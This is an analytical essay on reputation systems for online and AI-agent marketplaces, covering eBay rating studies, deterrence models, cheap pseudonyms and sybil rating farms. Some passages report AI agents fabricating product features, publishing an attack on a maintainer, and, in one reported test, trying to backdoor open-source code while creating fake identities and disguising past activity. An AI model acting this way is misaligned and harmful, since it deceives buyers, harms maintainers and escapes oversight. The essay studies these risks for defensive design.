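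Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran a randomised field experiment with a postcard dealer whose score was above 2,000. The dealer put together 200 matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual account and the other under one of seven new accounts that he also ran. The two lots went on sale in different weeks with the same information and starting price. Earlier studies had compared different sellers, so a higher price could have come from better descriptions or quicker replies, whereas in this experiment the same person did the work for both lots.

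In the 198 pairs that Resnick and colleagues analysed, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. They estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, though the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A follow-up with 35 pairs found no difference in what buyers would pay when a new account had one or two negative ratings, but a sample that small could easily miss an effect.

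Buyers may have been wrong to ignore those negative ratings. Resnick and colleagues also looked at 1999 eBay sales by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Sales led to a neutral or negative rating 0.71% of the time when the seller had no earlier ones, and 2.5% of the time when the seller had exactly one, although the second figure is based on only seven such ratings.

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a stronger response. Sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5% before their first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and had much less effect. Because the ratings were not randomly assigned, a seller losing interest in the business could have caused both the bad rating and the fall in sales. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave the market, and sellers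 received more negative ratings just before leaving than they had on average over their careers.

Negative ratings are rare, however. *Engineering cooperation*, by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, cites a 2015 finding by Nosko and Tadelis that eBay traders averaged 99.3% positive ratings, with a median of 100%. At least half of the traders therefore had a perfect percentage, so it couldn't be used to distinguish between them.

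Ratings can overstate how satisfied customers are. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Suppose a seller satisfies 900 of 1,000 customers, and 70% of the satisfied customers leave a rating but only 20% of the others do. The record will show 630 good ratings and 20 bad ones, which is 97% positive, although only 90% of customers were satisfied. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct the error.

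Fear of retaliation also discourages bad ratings. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, when eBay published each rating as soon as it came in. About 70% of traders left one. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have left ratings in 49% of sales, but they did so in 64%. When both left a problematic rating, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers took a median of 0.77 days to answer a negative rating with one of their own, compared with about three days to give a negative rating after receiving a positive one. Many sellers seem to have waited for the buyer's rating and then replied in kind, which gave unhappy buyers a reason to keep quiet.

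Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies. eBay could withhold ratings so that neither party could react to the other's, or let buyers give additional ratings that sellers could not answer. eBay adopted the additional ratings. Ending reciprocity altogether would have discouraged people from reporting sales that went well, which they do partly out of courtesy.

Ratings can also become less informative over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to raters applying lower standards. When that marketplace introduced a new kind of feedback, raters were candid while it was private, but inflation began once it became public. In their model, raters are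 worse off for giving a bad rating, and what counts as bad depends on how future customers read it. As high marks become normal, a mark that used to be respectable starts to look bad, so raters stop giving it.

### When software does the rating

Software removes some of these biases. A purchasing agent can easily rate every job, so the record need not leave out unhappy customers. Its operator can also define the scale in advance, for example by reserving 80 for a translation with only stylistic errors, which should slow the drift towards top marks. Retaliation remains possible wherever agents rate each other, because an operator can program its agent to answer every bad rating with another. Withholding both ratings until both agents have submitted them would work as well for software as for people.

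Judging quality is harder. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that tasks differ in how much work it takes to verify the result. Software can check a formal mathematical proof automatically, while open-ended research requires either a trusted supplier or expensive human review. Contract translation falls between the two. The law firm's purchasing agent can count the clauses and compare the figures, but may need a bilingual lawyer to tell whether an indemnity has kept its meaning. If the agent rates only what it can check itself, the score will mostly measure punctuality and formatting.

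A buyer's agent may also accept claims that it can't check. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a choice between an honest product listing and one for the same product with invented features. With one invented feature, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the false listing 80% of the time, and the other three did so at least 95% of the time. Preferring the longer feature list was reasonable for a buyer that couldn't check it. But if the buyer's agent still can't check after delivery, the seller will get a good rating for a feature that doesn't exist.

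The beta score counts each rating as independent evidence, but agents that run the same model may make the same mistakes. If a thousand such purchasing agents all miss the same mistranslation, the other 999 good ratings add almost nothing to the first.

An agent can also raise its score without improving, by accepting only easy jobs. Consider two hypothetical translators:

| | Success on easy jobs | Success on hard jobs | Hard jobs as a share of all jobs | Overall success |
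|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator A | 95% | 80% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Translator B | 93% | 70% | 10% | 90.7% |

Translator A is better at both kinds of work, but a buyer who requires 90% would hire Translator B, even for a hard job. Human professionals can choose their clients too, but software can instantly screen every request and decline any that might lower its average. Penalising refusals would be a mistake, since an agent helps its customers by turning down work it can't do well. Buyers need to compare agents on jobs similar to their own.

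### Scores for each task and type of check

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a framework that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Whenever someone verifies an agent's work, the system records the agent, the task, the verification method and its strength, the outcome and the time. The entry also has a field for later disputes, reversals and penalties. A method's strength depends on how much it reveals and how hard it is to fool. Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, ranks below automated tests, which rank below a review by an expert who tries to make the work fail. A card's score uses only entries for that type of task and gives more weight to strong and recent checks.

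Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that want to audit the security of a program controlling $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Agent β has done only 50 debugging tasks, with an 88% success rate, but also 30 security audits, 85% of which expert reviewers judged successful. A single pooled score would probably rank α higher because of its long debugging record, but the framework doesn't count that record for this job. Even if α also has ten security tasks that automated scanners checked, the framework ranks β higher because its evidence is stronger. The buyer's software can reject α or require a larger stake from it.

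Chishti and colleagues have not yet tested their proposed framework, which does not specify how to convert the ranking of methods into weights. The weights could determine which agent gets the job. β's beta score for security work is about 0.83. Suppose α passed all ten of its scanner checks. If a scanner check counts a fifth as much as an expert review, α scores 0.75 and loses to β. If it counts half as much, α scores 0.86 and wins.

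Requiring a minimum number of expert reviews would avoid this problem, but new agents would then need a way to earn them. Chishti and colleagues suggest starting newcomers on tasks in a restricted environment or requiring a higher stake from them. Verifiers can also collude with the agents they check, so the framework would need to assign verifiers at random and have others repeat some of their work.

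The categories can also be too broad or too narrow. An agent can still fill a single card for all contract translation with two-page confidentiality agreements, but most cards will be nearly empty if every combination of length, language and legal field has its own.

### Scoring sellers when nobody knows the truth

Separate cards don't help if raters have no reason to report honestly. Resnick and colleagues mention small payments as a way to encourage careful and honest ratings. A system that doesn't know the right answer could pay each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report on the same service. However, raters that run the same model may agree because they make the same mistakes, and colluding raters can agree in advance to submit any rating they choose.

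Yang and colleagues take a different approach, in which the platform never has to decide whether a particular complaint is true. In their simulated marketplace, language models write listings for real products and compete for customers. Under competitive pressure the models had fabrication rates of 63 to 80%, even with an instruction to be honest. The platform can't check the claims and sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. After each round it lowers the seller's reputation by a penalty:

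penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the seller's complaint rate, τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The constant λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues include it because they expect buyers to scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain about fewer of their lies. They assumed the size of this effect without measuring it.

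To set τ, the platform estimates how often buyers complain by mistake from the complaint rate of the sellers with the fewest complaints, then adds a margin. This works as long as honest sellers are the largest group. In the experiments τ was about 7.5%, so a seller with a 5% complaint rate was not penalized, while one with a 15% rate was penalized for the part above τ. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess was 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero.

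Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under either the beta score or a fading average, neither of which forgives mistaken complaints. The rule also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models that Yang and colleagues tested. A liar who knows τ can stay just below it, but can do little harm this way while mistaken complaints are rare. When satisfied buyers complained by mistake four times as often, the harm such a liar could cause without penalty rose from 2.3% to 12.5% of the maximum.

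The method fails when misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. This could easily happen with translated contracts, since a client who can't read the original may not notice a missing liability clause until there is a dispute. Yang and colleagues did not test the method with colluding sellers.

The penalty alone barely changed how often the sellers' models lied. It protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. Fabrication fell sharply only when the software responded to a drop in reputation by sending the model a short note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider its recent behavior. Without a lasting memory of the note, the models went back to inventing features once their reputations recovered.

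## When a good record deters misconduct and when abandoning it pays

A good record deters misconduct when whoever decides whether to cheat would lose more future income than the cheating brings in. Suppose the translation company's record earns it $400 a month more profit than a blank record would, and each month there is a 95% chance that the company will still be in business the next month. The record's expected future income is then

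$400 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = $400 × 0.95 / 0.05 = $7,600

If cheating would permanently destroy the record, the company loses by stealing $5,000 and gains by stealing $10,000. The 0.95 is a discount factor, the weight a decision-maker gives to income one period from now. It can reflect impatience as well as the risk of going out of business. It falls when an operator plans to quit, which fits Cabral and Hortacsu's finding that eBay sellers received more negative ratings just before they left. An owner who can sell the record has some reason to keep it clean until the sale.

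Cheating costs the company less if it can start again under another name. If it needs six months to build an equally good record, it loses only six months of the extra profit, or about $2,000. If it needs one month, it loses $380.

### Free names and the treatment of newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study how cooperation changes when people can freely replace their names. They cite a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After members exposed her, she told new stories in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse. Such hoaxes also hurt honest newcomers. After someone deceived a group for parents of premature babies, members began checking people's claims to be such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

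The model is a repeated game in which players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one does, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2. If both defect, each gets 0. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is using it.

If nobody can change names, a simple rule keeps everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defect against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round, so cheating benefits only someone who will probably have left by then. The rule fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

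Collective punishment could restore cooperation in theory, because nobody would want to cheat if everyone agreed to defect forever after a single defection. But one malicious player, or one player who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole group. Punishing for only a few rounds also fails in a large population, because somebody defects by mistake in almost every round.

A more robust arrangement is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. A cheat who took a new name would have to go through this again. If 10% of players leave each round and mistakes are rare, established players must defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers to deter cheats from changing names. The average payoff is then about 0.95 per round, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If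 25% leave each round, it falls to about 0.86. The loss is therefore larger in markets with many newcomers, and agent markets tend to have many.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. An established player must expect to earn more than a newcomer, by enough that cheating and starting again is not worthwhile. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for newcomers to give something up to established players, who gain at least part of what the newcomers lose.

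Dues can take many forms. In one online community for trading playing cards, a trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope to get one in return. New eBay sellers accept lower prices. Resnick and colleagues' postcard buyers would pay an established account 8.1% more, and this difference can be read as dues of the same kind. By the same reasoning, a new agent that works at a discount wastes less than one confined to trivial jobs, because its customers gain what it gives up. However, small jobs also limit the damage a dishonest newcomer can do, and the game does not account for this benefit.

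### Entry fees and names that cannot be replaced

An entry fee makes the dues explicit. A cheat who comes back has to pay again, so others can trust newcomers from the start. But one fee has to suit everyone. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, poor players value money 100 times as much as wealthy ones. Each unit of money is worth only 0.01 to a wealthy player, so if 10% of players leave each round, the fee would have to be at least 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor player would lose 111 by paying that fee and gain only about 10 from an average stay, so they would not join. Agent markets have the same problem, because a fee that deters an agent handling $50,000 payments would keep out one that translates documents for $4.

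A bond, or stake, charges only those who misbehave. Friedman and Resnick point out that somebody has to judge who misbehaved, whereas an entry fee needs no central authority.

They think a better solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary verifies each applicant's identity and issues at most one such name per person in each community. A blind signature, a cryptographic method, can hide the new name from the intermediary. They compare it to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside without the signer reading it. Members can trust a newcomer who has such a name, because the holder cannot exchange it for another. Members distrust anyone without one, which gives honest people a reason to apply. Ford and Strauss also blame disposable online identities for the lack of accountability, but do not think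 accountability requires people to give up anonymity. They propose "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends gets one virtual identity.

For agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because anyone can copy software. Each operator would get one permanent name and link all its agents to it. This would be less secure for companies than for people, since one person can register several companies. If the name covers every marketplace, misconduct in one is visible in all of them, but the name also links information about the operator's customers and lines of business that it might have good reasons to keep separate.

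### A model of an agent's temptation

Friedman and Resnick's players face the same stakes in every round. In a real market, a better record brings more business, and often more money to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this effect in a model of an agent that decides in each period whether to stay honest.

The agent's record consists of a score F, which measures how well customers rate the agent, and a depth M, which measures how much recent evidence supports that score. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine how much business the agent attracts, which Gatta and colleagues call v. In their simulations v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a score of 0.96 has a v of 0.10 if its depth is 0.01 and 0.88 if its depth is 0.81.

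An honest agent earns a fee on this business and chooses how much effort to put in. More effort costs more but leads to better ratings, which change the score through a fading average. An agent that cheats takes part of the money customers have entrusted to it, forfeits any stake, pays to get back into business, and continues with a worse record.

For an example in dollars, take a hypothetical agent that buys images and data sets with its customers' money:

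| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Money that customers entrust to the agent in one period | Varies |
| f | Honest fee per dollar of business | 0.05 |
| θ | Share of the money that the agent could steal | 0.5 |
| R | Cost of starting again after cheating | $10 |
| k | Stake required per dollar of business | 0 or 0.3 |
| a | Cost of locking up a dollar of stake for one period | 0.02 |

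### What pays more today

Consider only the current period. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the two choices bring in

honesty: fv − akv

cheating: θv − kv − R

Subtracting the first from the second shows that cheating pays more today if

[θ − f − k(1 − a)] v > R

Without a stake, this becomes 0.45v > 10, so cheating pays more once customers entrust the agent with more than about $22. With a 30% stake, it becomes 0.156v > 10, which raises the threshold to about $64. A stake of 46% would make the expression in brackets negative, so cheating today would never pay more, whatever the amount of business. The true thresholds are somewhat lower because an honest agent also spends money doing the work.

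The restart cost protects customers of small agents better than those of large ones. It is fixed at $10, while the amount an agent can steal grows with its business. An agent with $100 of business and no stake makes $40 by cheating and only $5 by being honest.

Comparing the gain from cheating with one period's income leaves out all future income, so it can't show whether the agent will cheat. An agent that earns $5 in every period might reasonably turn down a single gain of $40.

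### Adding future income

Gatta and colleagues account for future income by calculating the value of each combination of score and depth. This value is the most profit the agent could earn from that point on, with later income discounted and the option to cheat at any time. The agent cheats if today's income from cheating, plus the discounted value of the damaged record, exceeds the same total for honest work. They prove that a record's value never falls when its score or depth rises, so a good record is an asset that the agent can lose by cheating.

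The temptation to cheat can still grow as the record improves, because more business raises both future fees and the sum that the agent can steal now. The balance is easiest to see when records change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays almost constant. Without a stake, the agent earns fv in every period. With a discount factor of β, this stream is worth fv/(1 − β) in total, while cheating brings in θv once. A better record therefore makes cheating more tempting if

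θ > f / (1 − β)

With a 5% fee and half the money open to theft, a better record gives an agent more reason to be honest if β, the weight the agent puts on the future, is above 0.9, and less reason if β is below 0.9.

The next table applies the slow-change formula to the same example. It assumes that a cheat's new identity never attracts any business.

| Discount factor β | Cheating pays above, with no stake | Cheating pays above, with a 30% stake |
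|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the future) | $22 | $64 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $89 |
| 0.8 | $40 | Never |
| 0.95 | Never | Never |

These figures overstate how well a record deters cheating, because real cheats can rebuild their records. But they show that a stake and future income reinforce each other. At a discount factor of 0.8, a 30% stake makes cheating unprofitable at any amount of business, while for an agent that ignores the future, the same stake raises the threshold only to $64.

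Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a computer, with a 6% fee, 70% of the money open to theft, and discount factors from 0.925 to 0.975. As the stake or the discount factor rose, cheating was generally the best choice at a smaller share of the combinations of score and depth. In another set of runs, with slowly changing records and a discount factor of 0.9, a better record made cheating more tempting when there was no stake, and a large enough stake eliminated cheating. The slow-change formula became less accurate when new ratings had more weight, and a better record then increased temptation in some parts of the range and reduced it in others.

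The simulations use no data from real agents. The model assumes that ratings reflect the quality of the work, that no reviews are false, and that misconduct always damages the record. A market where cheats can hide their misconduct or buy praise would deter them less.

### Keeping a damaged identity or starting afresh

An agent that cheats may not need a new identity. If the translation agent steals from one customer, who rates it 0, its score of 96 falls by less than a point, whether the score is a plain average or one that slowly discounts older ratings. The agent also keeps its long rating history.

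Gatta and colleagues compare this outcome with one in which misconduct forces the agent to start again from almost nothing. Letting the agent keep its damaged record makes cheating more attractive, as long as that record is better than a blank one. Their proof assumes each record has the same future value under both rules. The simulations recalculate those values for each rule, and forced restarts still generally left fewer situations in which cheating was worthwhile.

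A reputation system should therefore not treat a proven theft as one more bad rating. It could, for example, attach a warning that purchasing agents check before they look at the average rating. But once a warning makes a record worse than a blank one, the agent's operator will abandon it. If new names are free, the harshest penalty a reputation system can impose is to return a cheat to a newcomer's position. Treating newcomers well weakens that penalty, which is the problem Friedman and Resnick identified.

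### What stakes cost honest agents

A stake adds a penalty that an agent can't escape by taking a new name, but honest agents have to lock up money too. In the example, a 30% stake costs the agent 0.6 cents per dollar of business, or 12% of its fee. If locking up a dollar cost 17 cents per period instead of 2, the stake would cost more than the whole fee, so honest work would lose money. Gatta and colleagues exclude such cases from their results, but warn that a stake requirement this heavy could encourage the cheating it was meant to prevent.

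Stakes can also affect the quality of honest work. Gatta and colleagues prove that for an agent that always stays honest, a larger stake never increases the most profitable level of effort and can reduce it. A larger stake lowers the profit on each dollar of business, so the agent has less reason to earn the good ratings that attract more business. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses, provided the operator would still mind losing them.

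In the model, a cheat always forfeits its stake, but in practice someone has to prove the misconduct first. That may be hard when the dispute is over whether a translator changed the meaning of an indemnity. If victims could prove only half of all thefts, a 30% stake would deter about as well as a 15% stake that was always forfeited, but honest agents would still have to post the full 30%.

Another approach is to leave the agent less to steal. Under ERC-8183, a standard that Ethereum developers proposed in February 2026, the customer pays into a contract, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money or the customer gets it back. This could protect the law firm's payment to the translation agent, but not the information in the sixty pages the firm sends. A confidential takeover price could be worth millions to an outsider, and a stake proportional to a $4 fee would do almost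 nothing to deter its theft.

### How automation shortens the build-up

All these calculations depend on how long it takes to build a record. When it takes years, an established agent has much to lose, and anyone who builds a reputation to exploit it must first do years of honest work. The attack on xz Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use, took this kind of patience.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the work of an attacker who used the name Jia Tan. Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, and more useful patches followed. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, emailed complaints about slow progress and pressed the project's only maintainer, an unpaid volunteer with health problems, to share control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time. In February 2024,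 nearly 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered it in March, before it reached the stable versions of most systems.

Reputation farming can be much cruder than this. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes accounts that approved code changes on GitHub more than a year after the projects had accepted them. Their profiles then showed approvals on well-known projects, although the accounts had contributed nothing. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, had not seen this lead directly to attacks.

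An AI agent can farm a reputation with real work. "Kai Gritun" opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and within two weeks had submitted 103 pull requests, or proposed code changes, to 95 projects. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that these led to 23 commits, or recorded changes, across 22 projects, some of them widely used. The account's profile did not disclose that it was an AI agent. A maintainer learned this only when the agent emailed him offering help and citing its accepted work. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the agent also discussed technical details with reviewers and offered paid services.

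Nobody reported any malicious act by Kai Gritun, and its code passed human review. The security company Socket called its activity reputation farming because the agent seemed to be collecting evidence of trustworthiness that it could turn into influence or income. An ambitious freelancer might do the same, but Socket's broader concern was that an attacker could use this method too.

Jia Tan gained the power to publish xz releases after more than a year of work with a single maintainer. Kai Gritun had a few small changes accepted in many projects within two weeks, which doesn't show that an agent could gain such power as quickly. But a buyer hiring an agent may look only for a few accepted changes. If the translation company could rebuild its record in two weeks, it would lose less than $200 in profit by cheating.

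Buyers can respond by giving less weight to records that grew quickly. For example, they could require an account to be at least a year old or look for customers who came back over many months. This would slow down someone who farms one account at a time, but a patient farmer could still age hundreds of accounts in parallel.

### Who can be deterred

Gatta and colleagues treat the agent and whoever controls it as a single decision-maker that wants future income. With today's agents, the operator receives the income, but the software may choose the action. Expecting to lose money later can deter an operator from telling its agent to steal, but it may not deter the software from choosing to steal, because the software may have no interest in the money.

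The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes misconduct by an agent whose operator was unknown. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, closed a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent then published an article attacking his character. Until the operator came forward, a bad reputation could attach only to the agent's name, which the operator could have replaced.

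An agent may also try to escape its record without instruction from its operator. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that in a 2026 test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to insert malicious code into public software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped the tests after discovering the attempt. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports that the agent created several fake identities to win a maintainer's approval. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

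That agent had no business to lose, but a bad reputation was still an obstacle to its task. This gives some support to Arbel and colleagues' argument that sanctions can influence software that pursues goals. It also shows that a sanction is weak if the software can avoid it by changing its name.

Operators can make an agent take its reputation into account by showing it the consequences. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models made up far fewer product features after the software sent them a note about their falling reputation and sales. An operator that cares about future income has a reason to build in such a warning, and to limit the agent's permissions and check its work. These limits and checks help against mistakes and hijacking, where nobody on the operator's side has decided to cheat.

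Some operators don't care about future income either. According to CSO Online, investigators suspect a government was behind the xz attack, and such an attacker accepts the work of building an honest record as part of the operation. A stake can deter an operator that ignores future income if it minds losing money now. If it doesn't, the forfeited stake can at least help compensate the victims.

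## Fake identities: how sybil farms work and what raises their cost

A good record is valuable because building one normally takes honest work. An operator that controls enough other identities can skip that work and write the ratings itself. If that costs only a few dollars, buyers learn little from the record, and the operator loses little by ruining it.

### Why an open system cannot rule out sybils

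Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which introduced the term, showed how hard it is to stop one party from posing as many. Douceur was studying peer-to-peer networks that protect a file by storing copies on several strangers' computers. The extra copies are useless if the strangers are one computer under several names. He asked how a participant could tell whether two strangers are different parties when it knows them only through their messages.

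Douceur's model favors the defender by assuming that every message arrives and that cryptography stops anyone from forging another participant's identity. A participant can learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests, or from identities it has already accepted. Douceur removed the authority and examined the other two sources.

A test for fake identities must require something that one party can't do several times at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit, but the weakest honest participant must still be able to pass. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore pass as ρ different identities. If the puzzle keeps an old laptop busy for a minute, an operator with a thousand times the computing power can create a thousand identities. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If newcomers take it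 one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create an unlimited number of identities.

Vouching has similar problems. Suppose participants accept anyone whom q accepted identities vouch for. Attackers who hold q accepted identities can then vouch for as many new ones as they like. Even an attacker with a single weak computer can gain multiple identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker shows a different name to each group of q participants, and each group vouches for the name it saw. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker gets 100 identities.

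Douceur concluded that a system without an authority can keep sybils out only if participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity simultaneously, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of faulty or dishonest participants in the whole system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They are especially so for agent markets, where a two-person company and the owner of a data centre can register on the same terms at any time.

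The result does not determine how much each fake identity costs, and a market can tolerate sybils that cost more than they earn. The authority can also be implicit. Douceur points out that a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that allocate those addresses. An explicit authority must ensure that nobody gets two identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that in practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive, and that the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

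### How a farm operates

A sybil farm starts by creating identities. On a blockchain, it generates keys and sends each new wallet a little money for fees. On an ordinary platform, it has to get each account past the sign-up checks. It then gives the identities a history, which may mean letting them age, making harmless transactions, or rating agents it has no stake in. The identities can then rate one another, or rate a client's agent for a fee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates the simplest case, in which an attacker uses three identities to report good experiences with a fourth. An attacker can also compromise other people's agents and use them to add ratings.

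The farm may use the result to win business for its own agents, or it may sell ratings or whole accounts. Either way, it can reuse the same identities for the next client. Because the farm spreads the cost of each identity over many sales, a defence that makes identities more expensive to create raises the price of a false rating by much less than the added cost per identity.

### Sybil ratings in ERC-8004

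Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three ERC-8004 networks, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026, and found 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appeared on 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC.

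Xiong and colleagues looked for sybils among the reviewers by tracing where each wallet's first funds came from. A new wallet normally needs some of the network's currency before it can post a rating, and the public ledger shows who sent that currency. The researchers grouped reviewers whose first funds came from the same wallet, along with any others those reviewers had gone on to fund. They also merged groups on different networks when the same address had funded both.

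| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median fee to post a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

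The paper's abstract gives slightly different shares of agents left without ratings: 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.

The percentages cover very different populations. On BSC, 59.2% is only 45 reviewers. One funder there funded 20 reviewers, who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the network's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. On Ethereum, most reviewers were flagged, but those who weren't wrote most of the ratings.

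Some groups of reviewers behaved much like sybil farms. On Ethereum, nine reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of them were scores of 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. At the median fee, those 800 ratings would have cost about $2.16 in total.

The purpose of the flagged ratings is less clear. On Ethereum they look like promotion. They went to 81% of the rated agents that listed a service, and when such an agent also had other ratings, they raised its score by a median of 16 points. On BSC and Base, they tended to lower scores slightly when an agent also had other ratings. On Base they were just as common for agents with no registration file, which nobody could have hired. Xiong and colleagues think this looks like automated seeding of reputations. They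 did not investigate whether any buyer lost money.

Other counts show many registrations and little use. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, examined Ethereum up to 9 June 2026 and found that 95% of agents had never been rated and only 35 had more than four raters. In early December, ASPERN counted 912,753 ratings across a larger set of networks, 34% of them from ten addresses. Of the 236,855 agents with any rating, 92% had exactly one rater. Gong cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found detailed evidence of activity for only a small subset of agents.

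### How the flagging could err

Two wallets can share a first funder without sharing an owner. Cryptocurrency exchanges often send many customers' withdrawals from the same wallet, so strangers whose wallets were first funded this way would appear to be one group. Xiong and colleagues excluded contracts as funders but do not report excluding exchanges. A company that sets up wallets for its users and pays their first fees would produce the same pattern. The study found platforms doing something similar with registrations. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 agent identities to different addresses.

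Repetitive ratings can also come from a legitimate monitoring service. A service that checks thousands of agents a day would post the same tags and similar scores from a few wallets. Many of the tags on Base concern contract risk and counterparty checks, which would fit such a service.

The ratings that cite a payment are the hardest to interpret. Base had 770 of these, and 713 (93%) came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the citation means little because nobody verifies it. However, they also traced 669 of the citations to real payments, so more than 600 of the flagged ratings cite one. Nearly all of that money went into a single escrow contract, which holds payments for many agents until they finish their work. It is unclear from the study's data whether the reviewers were real customers whose wallets a platform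 had funded or a farm was paying itself through the escrow.

The method also misses some sybils, since a careful farm can fund each wallet from a different source. The rule excludes contract-funded wallets, so it would not by itself have caught the 80 wallets on Base. Xiong and colleagues found those by separately tracing the contract's operator.

The abstract says that the flagged reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but the methods section more cautiously calls the groups candidates. That caution seems right for the exact percentages, but a separate test suggests that few of the ratings on Base came from paying customers. Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses for payments in USDC, a digital dollar. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other reviewers may have paid in another way or used a free service,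 but they can't have bought anything with USDC over x402 during the period.

### What a false reputation costs

At the median fees, 1,000 false ratings cost about $2.70 on Base and $55 on Ethereum. A new agent could meet the law firm's conditions of 500 ratings and an average above 90 with 500 false scores of 100, which would cost about $1.35 on Base or $27.50 on Ethereum. If each rating came from a new wallet, the operator would also pay to fund the wallets. This should less than double the total, because a simple transfer uses less computation than posting a rating.

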